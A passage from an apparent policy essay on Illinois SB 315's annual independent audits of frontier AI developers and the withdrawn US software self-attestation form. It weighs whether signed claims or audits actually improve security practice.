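Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and that neither California nor New York requires such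 audits. The law also gives employees an anonymous way to report problems inside the company.

But the audit covers the developer's framework for managing catastrophic risks. It doesn't cover whether the training data was licensed or the dataset list is complete. The part closest to the claims in a release attestation is security. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes. An auditor could therefore test whether an insider could have altered a model before anyone signed it.

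The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million. A first fine could cost less than an AAL-2 audit, so the published results will probably influence developers more than the fines do.

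### The US form for software suppliers

The US government has tried relying on signed claims from suppliers. In September 2022 the White House told federal agencies to get a signed statement from each software vendor that it had followed certain secure development practices. The standard form followed in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. The form was a self-attestation, so vendors assessed their own practices.

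The White House withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, gave three reasons: the "unproven and burdensome" process favoured compliance over real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements that suited their own needs, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, and they can also add a contract clause that requires a software inventory on request.

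In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, who heads the software security industry group SAFECode, disagrees that the form was a burden. He argues that any company with a mature security programme already produces the necessary records. His group's main concern was that the form covered only some of the recommended practices. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster expects more uncertainty for suppliers, since each agency can now ask for something different.

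### Paperwork or better practice?

Vought's memo gives no figures for what the form cost or whether it improved security. Lipner's argument doesn't settle the question either. If well-run companies already met the requirements, the form changed little for them, and any benefit must have come from weaker companies that improved before signing. Some may have done so and others may have signed without improving, but the government couldn't tell which without checks.

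Assessors scored LOGZONE 280 points lower than the company had scored itself on a 313-point scale, which suggests how far a signed claim can be from actual practice. This is a single case that became public because something was wrong, so it doesn't show how many contractors overstate their scores. But if the rule had required only a signature, the company's perfect score of 110 would have stayed on file.

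Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, list the risk of audits becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges for their proposal. Illinois's audit requirement carries that risk because each developer writes the framework that its auditor will check. A developer can pass easily by promising little and may fail if its promises are ambitious. Some industry groups still oppose the requirement, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary.

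Duties are more likely to improve practice if someone independent of the developer examines the underlying records and the developer can't predict which ones. The Illinois audits may provide some evidence on this from 2028. Carahsoft reports that developers will have to publish a summary and a redacted version of each audit within 30 days, so outsiders could check whether the same faults recur from year to year.
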